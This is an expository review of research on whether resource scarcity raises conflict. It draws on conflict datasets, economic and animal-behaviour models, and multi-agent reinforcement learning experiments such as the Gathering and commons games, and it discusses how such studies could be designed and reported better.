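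According to Mildner and colleagues, quantitative studies most often use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts a conflict only if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year and involves a government on at least one side. Two villages fighting over a well would not qualify. Since conflicts over scarce resources involve governments less often than conflicts over abundant ones, the government requirement could hide an effect of scarcity.

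The choice of death threshold can also determine whether a study finds a link. According to the review by Mildner and colleagues, Hauge and Ellingsen (1998) linked deforestation and freshwater availability to conflicts with at least 25 deaths a year but not to civil wars with at least 1,000. Burke and colleagues (2009) found that armed conflict in sub-Saharan Africa rose with temperature, but when Buhaug (2010) added smaller conflicts to the wars with more than 1,000 deaths, temperature no longer predicted conflict reliably. The death counts are also uncertain. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) gives a range of plausible values for each UCDP figure, so a conflict recorded just below a threshold may belong above it.

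Counting events avoids the death threshold but again requires choosing what to divide the counts by. ACLED, another widely used database, records violence and civil unrest event by event. In *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026), African countries with more people tended to have more recorded events (correlation 0.59). Larger populations contain more people who might fight and more who might report a fight. Dividing by population does not always change how regions compare. East Africa had the most events both in total and per million people, and Southern Africa was low on both measures.

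Reliance on news also introduces bias. *Nearby armed conflict affects girls' education in Africa* warns that UCDP data favour populous areas with good infrastructure, and that violence in remote places may have to be more serious to make the news. *Measuring the Impact of Armed Conflict on Population Health* points out that people who report attacks may also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal them. Miller, Kishi and colleagues (2022), who curate two such databases, accept in *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* that all data have biases.

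Reporting can change when a shortage begins, which can distort the measured effect of scarcity on conflict. Suppose a district has 20 violent incidents a year, with or without a drought, and reporters normally hear about ten. If a drought brings aid workers and journalists, who hear about 16, violence seems to have risen by 60%. If the drought instead drives away the people who would report violence, perhaps six incidents reach the news and violence seems to have fallen by 40%. Automated coding will not correct for these changes in reporting. *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* describes language models as a faster way to find events in text, in more languages, but with less corroboration.

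Many studies of abundance measure a country's resource wealth by its commodity exports as a share of national income. As Mildner and colleagues explain, this measures dependence on the resource more than abundance. If war ruined a country's factories but spared its oil wells, the country would appear richer in oil, and conflict would seem to go with abundance. Studies of scarcity also tend to concern land, water, forests and fish, while studies of abundance tend to concern oil, metals and diamonds, so a difference between their findings may reflect the kind of resource as much as the amount.

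### Studying the places already known for violence

A 2018 article in *Nature Climate Change* argued that research on climate and conflict had concentrated on countries already at war. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths appeared in the literature almost three times as often as countries with fewer, but those most at risk from climate change received no extra attention. Former British colonies were also over-represented, probably because data there were easier to get. The article concluded that the field overstates the link between climate and conflict. In *The Sophomore Curse*, Hendrix, who had reviewed the article for the journal, found the evidence for these biases compelling. He stressed the value of studying places that stay peaceful under severe climate stress, the "dogs that don't bark".

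A study needs to include peaceful places to tell whether scarcity makes violence more likely. If 200 districts have drought, 100 do not, and a tenth of each group is violent, then drought has made no difference, yet 20 of the 30 violent districts had one. Someone who studied only the violent districts would find drought in two thirds of them and might blame it. Homer-Dixon's project chose cases that appeared to show a link, in order to test the idea that environmental scarcity does not cause violence. Cases chosen that way can show that scarcity sometimes causes violence, but not how often.

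Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepted that the sampling was biased but denied that this made the link between climate and conflict look too strong. He argued that a more representative sample might just as well show a stronger link, and that correcting this kind of bias usually raises estimates. He also pointed out that two of the studies criticised for choosing cases because they involved conflict had found little or no role for climate.

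Levy is right that the bias alone does not determine the direction of the error. In a statistical comparison, leaving out peaceful places can hide a real effect, because the remaining places, dry and wet, are all violent. In a set of case histories where every case has both a drought and a war, the same omission can lead readers to see a cause that may not be there. Hendrix notes that the quantitative studies also include observations without conflict from the same countries and regions, so this bias affects them less.

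Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019), in *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, then repeated the test with a broader measure of scholarly attention, taken from searches of leading journals. They found weaker evidence that researchers favour countries at war, but countries more exposed to climate stress did receive more attention. The preference for convenient places was even stronger than the original article suggested. The literature may therefore be less biased towards countries at war than the article claimed, but it is still uncertain how far the literature's findings apply to places that few researchers visit.

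Experimenters can make the same mistake when they choose a game. If they test scarcity only in games where agents have a weapon and are known to use it, they cannot learn how often shortage leads to fighting across the situations agents might face. They also need games in which agents could fight but mostly do not.

### What a study has to report

Before anyone can compare one study's result with another's, each study has to report:

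- what the researchers varied (stock, renewal rate, number of users or distribution), at which levels, and whether the users could affect the supply themselves
- where the resource was, how predictable it was, and what running out cost
- separate totals for attempts, successful attacks, losses, thefts, threats and overuse, with the time or opportunities available for each
- who or what classified the events, and how often it was wrong under scarcity and under abundance
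- how the researchers chose the games or places, and the results from every run or place, including the peaceful ones

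## Working out in advance when scarcity should raise fighting

Economists and biologists have both worked out when a resource is worth fighting over. The very small model below captures much of their reasoning, but it is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

### Two harvesters and one field

Two agents pick apples from the same field. Each can pick at most *h* apples per step, and *g* new apples appear per step, so scarcity here means a low renewal rate. Unpicked apples rot, and in peace the agents share the crop equally. Either agent can remove the other for *N* steps. To do so it must spend *c* steps aiming, when it picks nothing, and pay a fixed cost *k*, such as ammunition or damage, counted in apples. Its net gain from attacking is:

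$$N\,[\min(h,g)-\min(h,g/2)]\;-\;c\,\min(h,g/2)\;-\;k$$

An agent alone in the field picks min(*h*, *g*) apples per step, and in peace it picks min(*h*, *g*/2). The first term is therefore the prize, the extra apples the attacker gets while its rival is away. The second is the opportunity cost, what an agent gives up by fighting instead of gathering. With *h* = 1, *N* = 25, *c* = 5 and *k* = 3, the results are:

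| New apples per step (*g*) | Extra apples while alone | Apples missed while aiming | Fixed cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −8 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 |

At two apples per step, both agents already pick as fast as they can, so neither gains from removing the other. The incentive to attack is greatest at one apple per step, when a single agent can just pick the whole supply. Below that, an attacker still doubles its intake, but the gain shrinks with the supply while the loss from attacking stays fixed at three apples. Attacking yields a net gain only between 0.3 and about 1.47 apples per step. Reducing the supply can therefore create a motive to fight, as when it falls from 1.5 to 1, or remove one, as when it falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

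The motive disappears under extreme scarcity only because attacking carries a fixed penalty, *k*. If *k* is zero, attacking at 0.2 apples per step gains two apples instead of losing one, and it remains worthwhile however rare apples become. Gathering is close to this case, since firing the beam took only time. The model fits Gathering's main results: agents fired more when apples were slow to return and did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful. This is weak support because the results were known before the model was built. A better test would subtract reward for every shot and see whether firing drops again when apples are very rare.

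How long a hit removes the rival matters as much as the supply. If the rival is gone for only 10 steps, attacking is never worthwhile at any supply. If the rival is gone for 100 steps, attacking is worthwhile at supplies as low as about 0.06 apples per step. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* reports a related result from a model of adversaries who cannot enforce long-term agreements about arms. The more they value the future, the more likely open conflict becomes, because only victory brings lasting supremacy.

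### Misses, reprisals and fear

The calculation so far assumes that every attack succeeds, nobody retaliates, shares are equal, and an apple later is worth as much as an apple now. If attacks can miss, the attacker still gives up just as much to attack but wins the prize only some of the time. To gain overall, it must succeed more than 44% of the time at one apple per step, and more than 68% at half an apple.

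Retaliation can remove the motive to attack. If the victim is certain to return and remove the attacker for 25 steps, the attacker loses at least as much in those steps as it gained while alone, at every level of supply.

Unequal shares have the opposite effect on the poorer agent, giving it more reason to attack because it gives up fewer apples while aiming and has more to take. If it gets only a fifth of the crop when 0.2 apples appear per step, it gains 0.8 apples by attacking, whereas an agent with an equal share would lose one apple.

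Agents may also attack to protect themselves. Suppose the rival will attack with probability *q* unless the agent removes it first, and that a removed rival does not try again when it returns. Striking first then saves the agent, on average, *q* times what it would have picked in 25 peaceful steps. At 0.2 apples per step, an attack is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.4. At two apples per step, the threshold falls to 0.32, because an agent with plenty has more to lose by being removed. Abundance therefore takes away the incentive to attack for more apples, but two agents that expect an attack might still fight to protect themselves.

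The rival's probability of attacking will also depend on supply. *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) presents a theory of this dependence for people. A group that mobilises gives up peacetime income, but it can seize resources and protect itself against attack. Economic conditions change how much income it gives up, and therefore how likely each side is to be attacked. A shortage that gives one side a reason to attack can therefore give the other side a reason to attack as well.

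### When an agent can starve

Suppose each harvester is permanently out of the game if it gets fewer than four apples during the 30 steps an attack takes (five aiming and 25 alone). Suppose also that the fixed penalty is a loss of points, not food.

At 0.2 apples per step, a peaceful agent picks three apples and starves, while an attacker picks five and survives. Attacking still leaves the agent one point worse off over those 30 steps, but any agent that can expect more than one point from the rest of its life should now attack. This applies between 0.16 and about 0.27 apples per step, where agents had no reason to fight in the original model. Below 0.16, the whole field cannot feed even one agent, so attacking no longer helps it survive.

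The same need for food can prevent an attack. If attacking uses up a fixed amount of food, the attacker has two apples left at 0.2 apples per step, fewer than it would have had in peace. At half an apple per step, where attacking is normally the better choice, an agent with no reserves might not last five steps without eating. A survival threshold should increase fighting only if a fight brings in enough food, soon enough, without using up much.

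### A fixed pile and a crowded field

The prediction changes if the apples never grow back. With the original costs, and with play continuing until the pile is gone, an agent gains seven apples by removing its rival, whether the pile holds 30 apples or 3,000. Any apple the rival doesn't take stays in the pile, so a large pile does not remove the motive to fight the way fast regrowth does. Below 30 apples the gain shrinks, and at 16 it reaches zero. A smaller pile therefore reduces the motive or leaves it unchanged, unless the game would have ended before the larger pile ran out.

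Adding agents has a different effect again. With two apples per step and two agents, an attacker loses eight apples. A third agent creates a shortage, and attacking one rival then gains two apples. With a fourth agent, an attacker loses about 1.3. Four agents sharing two apples get half an apple each, the same as two agents sharing one, but an attacker in the pair gains seven apples. In the group of four, the attacker has to share the victim's apples with two others. This would help explain why the medaka fish that Grant, Levitt and Gaboury studied fought less in larger groups even when the number of competitors per unit of resource stayed the same.

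### Wages and loot

In the apple field, a shortage lowers both the prize and the opportunity cost of fighting, because both consist of the same apples. In a whole economy, the two can move separately. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models an economy with two industries. One relies mostly on capital, such as oil wells and machinery, and the other mostly on labour, as much farming does. People can work in either industry or turn to appropriation, which produces nothing and takes a share of what the industries produce. Appropriation ranges from stealing car stereos to running a guerrilla army.

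People move into appropriation until it pays no better than work. If *L* is the total amount of labour, *L*<sub>A</sub> the part that goes into appropriation, *A*(*L*<sub>A</sub>) the share of output that it takes, *K* the amount of capital, *r* the return on capital and *w* the wage, the balance is:

$$A(L_A)=\frac{L_A}{(r/w)\,K+L}$$

People spend more labour taking from others when the return on capital rises relative to the wage. If the price of oil, a capital-intensive product, rises, the oil industry expands and farming contracts. Farming releases more workers than oil can absorb at the old wage, so wages fall while there is more to steal. In one of the paper's numerical examples, with 100 units each of labour and capital, raising the capital-intensive product's price from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the labour spent on appropriation from about 23 units to about 36. Technical progress in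 the capital-intensive industry has the same effect. In another example, a 5% improvement raises total output, but larger improvements lower it because so many people leave work to take from others.

The prize effect is the incentive to fight that comes from having more to win. Whether it outweighs opportunity cost depends on what has become scarce. If crops fail while oil wells keep producing, work pays less but the loot remains, so fighting should increase. If the oil runs out while farms do well, fighting should decrease. This result holds only if appropriation uses more labour relative to capital than the economy as a whole does. Consistent with this pattern, Ciccone (2025) found in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* that higher prices for farm exports made civil war less likely to begin.

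An experimenter could separate the two effects in learned agents by giving them a safe job that earns points and a resource they can seize. Lowering the points the job earns should increase attacks, and shrinking the resource should reduce them. The Gathering game could not separate the two effects because its agents' only work was picking the apples they fought over.

### A bad year and a poor country

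A shortage's timing can also lower the opportunity cost of attacking without changing the prize. Suppose the field normally produces one apple per step, but only 0.2 during the five steps in which an attacker would be aiming. Attacking then gains nine apples instead of seven, because the agent forgoes fewer apples while it aims and the prize stays the same. If the shortage lasted, attacking would leave the agent one apple worse off. In a field that normally produces two apples per step, a brief shortage still gives no reason to attack, since the rival will not reduce the agent's harvest once the apples return.

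Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, used this distinction to examine two patterns among people: poor countries have more civil wars, and civil wars begin when countries suffer a sudden loss of income. A common explanation for both is that people with little income give up little by fighting. In their model, a group keeps the peace if:

$$\theta\,[1-2p(1-d)]\;\ge\;\delta\,[\,p\,V_{\text{win}}-V_{\text{peace}}\,]$$

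Here θ is this year's output, *p* is an attacker's chance of winning, *d* is the share of output that fighting destroys, and δ is the weight on the future. *V*<sub>win</sub> and *V*<sub>peace</sub> are the values of the future after victory and under continued peace. The left side is what the attacker loses this year by attacking, and the right side is what the attacker expects to gain later. A bad year shrinks only the left side, so a bad enough year can lead to war. Lasting poverty also shrinks the right side, because a poor country is worth less to whoever wins it. Low opportunity cost can therefore explain wars after a sudden loss, but not why poor countries have more wars.

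Rainfall seems to offer a clean test, since a dry year lowers farm income without making the land less valuable for long. *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict* (Ciccone, 2013) revisited the data on sub-Saharan Africa that Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti used in 2004 to link falling income to conflict. In these data, one percentage point more rain raised income growth by 0.06 percentage points in the same year, and the effect on income was gone after two years.

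The earlier study measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next. Ciccone objected that this measure doesn't distinguish a bad year from an ordinary year after a good one, because rainfall drops in both. When he used the amount of rain instead, one percentage point less rain went with a risk of conflict 0.12 to 0.16 percentage points lower two years later, the opposite of what one would expect from opportunity cost. He concluded that temporary losses of income reduced conflict in these data.

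The rainfall result is a problem for the theory but doesn't refute it. Two of the three estimates are statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. A two-year delay is also odd, because people give up least by fighting during the drought itself. For the year of the drought and the year after, his estimates are in the direction the theory predicts but are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

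### When a dwindling stock gains value

Each apple in the harvester model is worth the same however few there are, whereas people will pay much more for oil and water as they run short. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models one country that owns a non-renewable resource and another that buys it but can invade instead. Whether depletion makes invasion more attractive depends on the elasticity of demand, σ, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

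In the simplest case, an invader that pays for enough arms captures the whole stock. Its gain from war over peaceful trade is:

$$(1-\beta^{\sigma})^{-1/\sigma}\,e^{\,1-1/\sigma}\;-\;\ell$$

Here *e* is the stock that remains, β is the weight on the next period and ℓ is the cost of the arms. The first term is the value of everything the buyer would otherwise pay for the resource from now on. If σ is 0.5, the exponent on *e* is −1, so halving the stock doubles this value and makes war more attractive. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, and halving the stock cuts the value by about 29%. For oil, Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run estimates of σ between 0.01 and 0.1, and higher long-run estimates that are still below 1.

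Even when elasticity is below 1, an invader that cannot capture a large enough share of the stock does better to go on buying, because war destroys part of it. If the invader can capture enough, private firms in the owner's country bring the invasion forward. They expect to lose whatever is still in the ground when it comes, so they sell sooner. If nothing limits how fast they can extract, war comes at the start or not at all. The owner's government can sometimes prevent war by taking control of sales and slowing them down. This can also backfire, because the buyer then arms itself continually to get good terms, and the owner indirectly pays for those arms.

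The model also comes close to including a survival threshold. If elasticity is constant and below 1, having none of the resource is infinitely bad for the buyer, so it would rather attack while there is still something to take. Unlike the starving harvester, it never finds the stock too small to be worth fighting over. The same assumption removes the hump from the harvester model. If elasticity is 0.5 and an apple is worth one point when one appears per step, an apple is worth 25 points when 0.2 appear per step, and attacking gains 47 points instead of losing one point.

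Gathering excluded this effect because an apple was worth one point however rare it was. To represent buyers of oil, or of computing time that customers cannot do without, an experimenter would have to raise the reward per unit as supply fell.

### What animals defend

Biologists reached a similar account by observing territories. Brown (1964) argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* that natural selection favours aggression over scarce resources only if defending them is worth the time, energy and risk. He called this economic defendability. Brandt's cormorants do not defend food, however scarce it is, because they feed at sea, where no bird could guard a patch of water. But they defend a few feet around the nest, because good nesting space is often limited.

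When food is abundant, animals may still fight over something else, as male sage grouse do. A male could guard food for his young, but there is enough for all of them during the breeding season, so guarding it would waste his time. This leaves males free to fight over display grounds, where a few dominant birds get most of the matings. A study that counted only fights over food would miss this conflict.

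Brown expected aggression to rise with competition wherever defence was possible. Later models instead predicted that aggression would peak at intermediate food levels, for reasons similar to those in the harvesters' case. When food is rich, there is little to gain by defending it, and when it is very poor, defending it isn't worth the effort. Grant, Girard and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids*, tested this on young fish competing for short-lived patches of food and found the peak. Toobaie and Grant (2013), in *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*, studied the question in young rainbow trout and distinguished whether a fish defends a territory from how large a territory it defends.

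Only a handful of studies have found the full hump, in which aggression rises as food increases from very scarce levels and then falls as food becomes abundant. Many studies find the fall, and fewer find the rise. One reason may be that few experiments test extreme scarcity. Taken alone, the most common result would suggest that scarcity always makes animals more aggressive.

Some animals fit neither half of the hump. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) describe earlier work in which rufous hummingbirds responded to a loss of flowers by enlarging their territories, but spent the same amount of time defending them. That work did not measure how often other birds intruded, so rivals may also have changed their behaviour. Pereira and Bessa (2022) compared Congo tilapia in two areas, a crowded one where people fed the fish and a sparser one where they did not. The fish were equally aggressive in both,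 except that offering food provoked aggression in the unfed area. The areas differed in both food and crowding, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The exception resembles the reverse of the brief shortage in the harvester model, since fighting starts when food suddenly arrives where it is normally scarce.

### Predictions for different kinds of scarcity

The predictions below are about an agent's motive to attack. They assume that attacks usually succeed and that retaliation is unlikely, unless otherwise noted in the row.

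| Kind of scarcity | Predicted effect on fighting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal slows from plenty to what one agent could harvest alone | Raises it | A rival's absence starts to be worth something |
| Renewal slows further, and attacks have a fixed cost | Lowers it | The prize shrinks but the fixed cost does not |
| Renewal slows further, and attacks cost only time | Attacking still pays | The prize and the opportunity cost shrink together |
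| A brief shortage of something normally contested | Raises it | Fighting costs less now, and the prize is unchanged |
| A brief shortage of something normally plentiful | No change | The rival will not matter once supply recovers |
| A smaller stock that never renews | Lowers it, or no change if the stock is still large | There is less to win, and a large stock never removed the motive |
| More agents sharing the same supply | Raises it at first, then lowers it | The attacker has to share the victim's portion with others |
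| A very small supply that becomes unequal | Raises it for the poorer agent | It has more to take and less to give up |
| Other work pays less, but the prize stays the same | Raises it | Opportunity cost falls |
| The prize shrinks, but other work pays the same | Lowers it | The prize effect weakens |
| A dwindling resource, elasticity of demand below 1 | Raises it if an attacker can capture enough | The total value rises as the amount falls |
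| A dwindling resource, elasticity of demand above 1 | Lowers it | The total value falls with the amount |
| Too little for two agents to survive, but enough for one | Raises it if fighting uses little food | Peace means starvation |
| Too little for even one agent to survive | No survival motive | Winning would not save the attacker |
| Scarcity of something no agent can guard | No change | An attack does not secure the resource |
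| Any scarcity, with certain and equal retaliation | No change | The attacker later loses at least what it gained |

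## Testing reinforcement learners and ruling out other causes

The experimenters set how scarce apples were in Gathering, but in Perolat and colleagues' commons game the agents create the shortage themselves by picking too fast. The commons experiment gives an unusually clear record of how fighting and shortage affect each other as the agents learn. It also shows that a tester has to rule out many other explanations before attributing the fighting to scarcity.

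### Learners that make their own shortage

Twelve agents share a map. The chance that a picked apple returns at any given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of its place:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

When an agent thins a patch from five nearby apples to two, regrowth falls to a tenth of its previous rate. One hit from the beam removes a rival for 25 steps, and the attacker loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming. The standard networks and discount factor were the same as in Gathering. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples, so these learners were capable of restraint.

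With twelve agents, the restraint disappeared. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents gained nothing from the beam and soon learned not to use it. They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500, as agents learned that where apples were very scarce, they could remove a rival and take what it would have picked. With more training, they did the same where apples were more plentiful, and the total harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

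The fighting helped because it reduced the number of harvesters. If, for illustration, a beam hit each agent after every 50 steps of play, each would spend a third of its time out of the game, and on average eight agents would harvest instead of twelve. Perolat and colleagues tested this explanation by disabling the beam. Without it, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and their harvesting was considerably less sustainable. This is good evidence that the removals protected the apples, but it doesn't show whether it mattered who removed whom. Removing agents at random, equally often, might have worked just as well.

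Conflict therefore followed scarcity and also relieved it, which makes it hard to apply the simple claim that scarcity makes agents more prone to conflict. The fighting spread as the apples recovered, which suggests that scarcity was not the only cause. The reason may be that unpicked apples help more grow in the commons game, so an agent can gain by removing rivals from even a full patch. The harvester model assumed that unpicked apples rot, so a rival's absence is worth nothing when apples are plentiful.

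The order of events is also weak evidence that scarcity started the fighting. By episode 1,500 the agents had both fewer apples and more practice, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Part of the early calm may be an artefact of the training method. Agents begin by choosing every action at random, which fires the beam one time in eight, and they act randomly less often as training continues.

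In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out and let the apples there regrow, while the unarmed agents exhausted the rest. The armed agent collected more than they did. When all twelve could fire, how well guarding territory worked depended on the layout of the map. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to guard one took most of the apples for a long time. Where one region was richer than the others, the agents that learned later never caught up.

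To find out how much agents gained from using the beam, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that used it with agents that did not, in different proportions. After 3,000 episodes, an agent collected more by using the beam, regardless of how many others used it. The group did best when seven agents did not use it. Some fighting was therefore better for the group than none, but individual incentives led to more than was best.

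### Enough runs, including the failed ones

Chance events early in training can determine whether learners end up fighting, so a test needs many runs at each level of resource supply. The test has failed if runs at the same level differ as much as runs at different levels, or if the result comes from a single run.

A single run skewed an average in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues evolved populations of small neural networks that had to find food and water and could kill each other. In one of their smaller worlds, agents that could see spent 1.1% of their time attacking, and blind agents averaged 14.8%. One of the four blind populations raised that average by attacking 56% of the time, in a run that ended in extinction. The other three attacked between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time. Without the extinct population's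 run, which Bejjani and colleagues flag as an outlier, the blind agents were no more aggressive than the sighted ones.

Leaving out failed runs is also risky. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey that gathered food and predators that ate the prey. Both learned by trial and error, and what they found rewarding evolved over generations. The prey's food was replaced at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 items per step. Because of extinctions, the researchers used five of six runs at the slowest rate but only five of 13 at the fastest.

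Dropping runs that end in extinction is reasonable for studying what survivors evolve, but it will make abundance look peaceful if the most aggressive populations are also the most likely to die out. A run that Kanagawa and Doya lost under different conditions, with wide-mouthed predators, hints at this. The predators' reward for eating was high shortly before the prey collapsed and the predators died out. A study of aggression should report the extinctions at each level of supply, and each lost population's attack rate until it died out.

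The number of runs varies considerably between studies. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, trained each type of agent three times on every game in a suite of more than 50. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) reports conflicts per step in a harvesting game, averaged over 30 runs. Computing time is becoming a weaker reason for doing few runs, because Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt several of the Melting Pot games to run on graphics processors, and agents train on them at least 50 times as fast.

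### From famine to glut

Fighting may peak at an intermediate supply, so the levels tested should range from more apples than the agents can pick to so few that an attack hardly gains anything. If the attack rate is still rising at the scarcest level, the range was too narrow. Leibo and colleagues did reach the plentiful end.

Testers also have to keep the supply per agent at the level they chose, which is difficult when agents can reproduce. Bejjani and colleagues varied how many squares of the map started with biomass, a material that agents need for offspring. Raising that share from a sixteenth to half increased the largest population from about 1,600 agents to about 5,400, so the additional agents took up much of the extra supply. The researchers had disabled attacks in those runs, so the results don't show whether richer worlds were more violent, though they could have tested this with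 the same simulator.

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, speeding up food regrowth from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step cut the average number of prey from about 375 to 342 and raised the number of predators from 18.5 to 25.4. In effect, the extra food fed the predators. They attacked prey to eat them, not to compete for a shared resource, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim about scarcity. But it shows that abundance can change the mix of agents that could fight.

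Among the prey, scarce food favoured agents that found the sight of other prey unpleasant and kept apart. Agents may respond to scarcity by spreading out if they have room, but a cramped test map prevents this.

### A beam that does nothing

Disabling the beam in the commons game showed how fighting affects the supply. A better control for testing whether scarcity makes agents fight more is a beam that they can fire but that has no effect.

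When a Gathering agent has no apple in reach, its value estimates for the eight actions may be close together, so small errors can determine which is highest. Agents with few apples to collect might therefore fire their beams often because of these errors alone. If they also fire a harmless beam more when apples are scarce, that part of the increase is noise rather than conflict.

Leibo and colleagues report no such control. Their other results suggest that the agents were not firing purely at random, because the firing rate also depended on how long a hit kept the rival away. The length of that absence should not affect an agent that fires only because it has nothing better to do. It is still unknown how much of the rise in firing under scarcity was noise.

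### Moving trained agents between scarcity and plenty

An agent trained where apples were scarce may have learned to fire at any rival in sight, or to fire only when it sees few apples. These two behaviors look the same in the training results. A tester can tell them apart by stopping the learning, swapping agents between scarce and plentiful fields, and counting the shots. If each group keeps its old firing rate, current supply is not causing the fighting, and adding apples will not reduce it. Scarcity during training could still be the cause, but that is a separate claim and would need a different remedy.

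Leibo and colleagues came very close to running this test. To estimate payoffs, they matched agents trained in plentiful fields with agents trained in scarce ones at every combination of settings, but they published only the agents' scores, not how often they fired. Any repeat with the same agents would be limited by their lack of memory. They cannot tell how fast apples grow back, so they could respond to scarcity only through how many apples they see.

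In the commons experiment, agents that began attacking when apples were very scarce kept attacking when apples were more plentiful. This could be habit, but the agents were still learning, so they may have continued because removing rivals still increased their reward.

*Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou and colleagues, contains more than 250 transfer tests, and its games include three called Territory and three versions of the commons game. Agents can train without limit in the same physical environment used for testing, so the tests change the other players but not the resource supply. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, which would not reflect a rise in attacks that left rewards unchanged. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) includes a more suitable game, in which six players have beams and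 the patches of apples vary in density. An experimenter could train players on the sparse levels and test them on the dense ones.

### Equal chances to learn

Network size and discounting changed how often agents fired in Gathering, so both must be the same at every level of supply. Training is harder to match, because two agents may train for the same number of steps while one finds 200 apples per episode and the other finds 20, which gives the second far less reward to learn from. A lower attack rate where apples are very scarce might then only mean that the agents had not yet learned to aim.

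The commons experiment shows that results can depend heavily on when in training the agents are tested. After 800 episodes, the agents were peaceful and had plenty of apples. After 1,400, they had stripped the map, but fighting had not yet spread. After 4,000, they were fighting and had apples again. If the gap in conflict between scarce and plentiful conditions keeps changing as training continues, the agents were tested before their behaviour settled. In Gathering, the gap appeared early and mostly lasted, which counts in that experiment's favour.

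### More rivals, and something to do besides shooting

A test should use several group sizes, with the supply per agent held constant, because an attacker in a larger group has to share the benefit of attacking. If the effect of scarcity disappears as the group grows, the effect was specific to pairs. It is somewhat reassuring that agents in the commons game learned to attack even in a group of twelve.

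Agents in larger groups can also take sides. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), agents care about rivals in proportion to the genes they share. The researchers expect that scarcity might limit cooperation to close relatives, for instance those sharing more than half their genes. If A shares 60% with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, B and C would fight each other but not A. This is a prediction, not a measurement, but it means that an average attack rate could hide large differences between how agents treat relatives and how they treat others.

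Multiple agents can also share a single interest. When Gallego had language models write programs for Gathering, all ten agents ran the same program, and the models were told to raise the average reward. Shooting a rival then only moves apples from one copy of the program to another. Yet models shown only the average reward wrote elaborate combat routines, while models shown measures of group welfare wrote peaceful programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger of the two models tested, the ten agents together collected almost the same number of apples per step either way (4.58 and 4.59). The combat code is hard to explain as a response to scarcity, because apples returned every 25 steps in both cases and no agent's interests differed from the group's.

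Agents also need a way to get food from a rival without removing that rival. If shooting is the only way one agent can act on another, scarcity can only change how much agents shoot. The experimenter could add an action that lets an agent give away an apple or trade it for something else. If attacks then drop sharply at every level of supply, the lack of such an option contributed as much to the original result as scarcity did.

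Evolutionary models suggest that this could matter. Pereda and colleagues (2017) modelled hunter-gatherers who could share food. Under moderate shortage, the population settled on sharing whatever each member did not need to survive. Pereda's agents had no weapon, so reinforcement learners with a beam might not do the same. A direct test could combine two games that are currently separate in Guo and colleagues' suite, a gift-giving game and a harvest game in which agents use a beam to defend rooms full of apples. The suite's own measure for the harvest games is the number of apples left on the map, which shows overuse but not fighting.

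### Has anyone repeated the apple experiment?

There is no known independent repeat of the 2017 sweep, with new agents trained at each of several regrowth rates. One may exist in an appendix, but it would be harder to find because papers use the name "Gathering" for different games. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) uses the original two-agent game, but apples always return after 40 frames. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) has experiments on "Gathering" that use the commons game. The game's popularity with researchers doesn't confirm the scarcity result, which for now rests on one team's work with one kind of learner.

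The depletion that Perolat's team saw in the commons experiment has been easier to reproduce than the rest of their results. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, rebuilt the game with ten deep Q-learners and trained them ten times. Without any added mechanism, the harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to roughly 50. The average time at which agents collected apples fell from about step 480 to about step 260, so they were stripping the map earlier and earlier.

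Wu describes the recovery as a finding of earlier work but reports none in the new runs, although the agents had the same kind of beam and trained for more than 5,000 episodes. The two versions differ in the number of agents, how far each can see, and the underlying code, and any of these might explain the different result. Fighting therefore does not always restore the apples, even when agents have a beam and apples are scarce.

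Harvests can also improve without more fighting. When Wu added a reputation score, which lowered an agent's reward if others saw it take the last apples or fire at agents in good standing, harvests rose above 110 apples per agent and removals fell. *In Trust We Survive* reports that agents with a trust mechanism also clashed less and left more of the resource standing. In both cases the researchers changed how the agents learned, so the results are weak evidence about what scarcity does by itself. They do show that the link between more fighting and more apples is specific to one version of the game.

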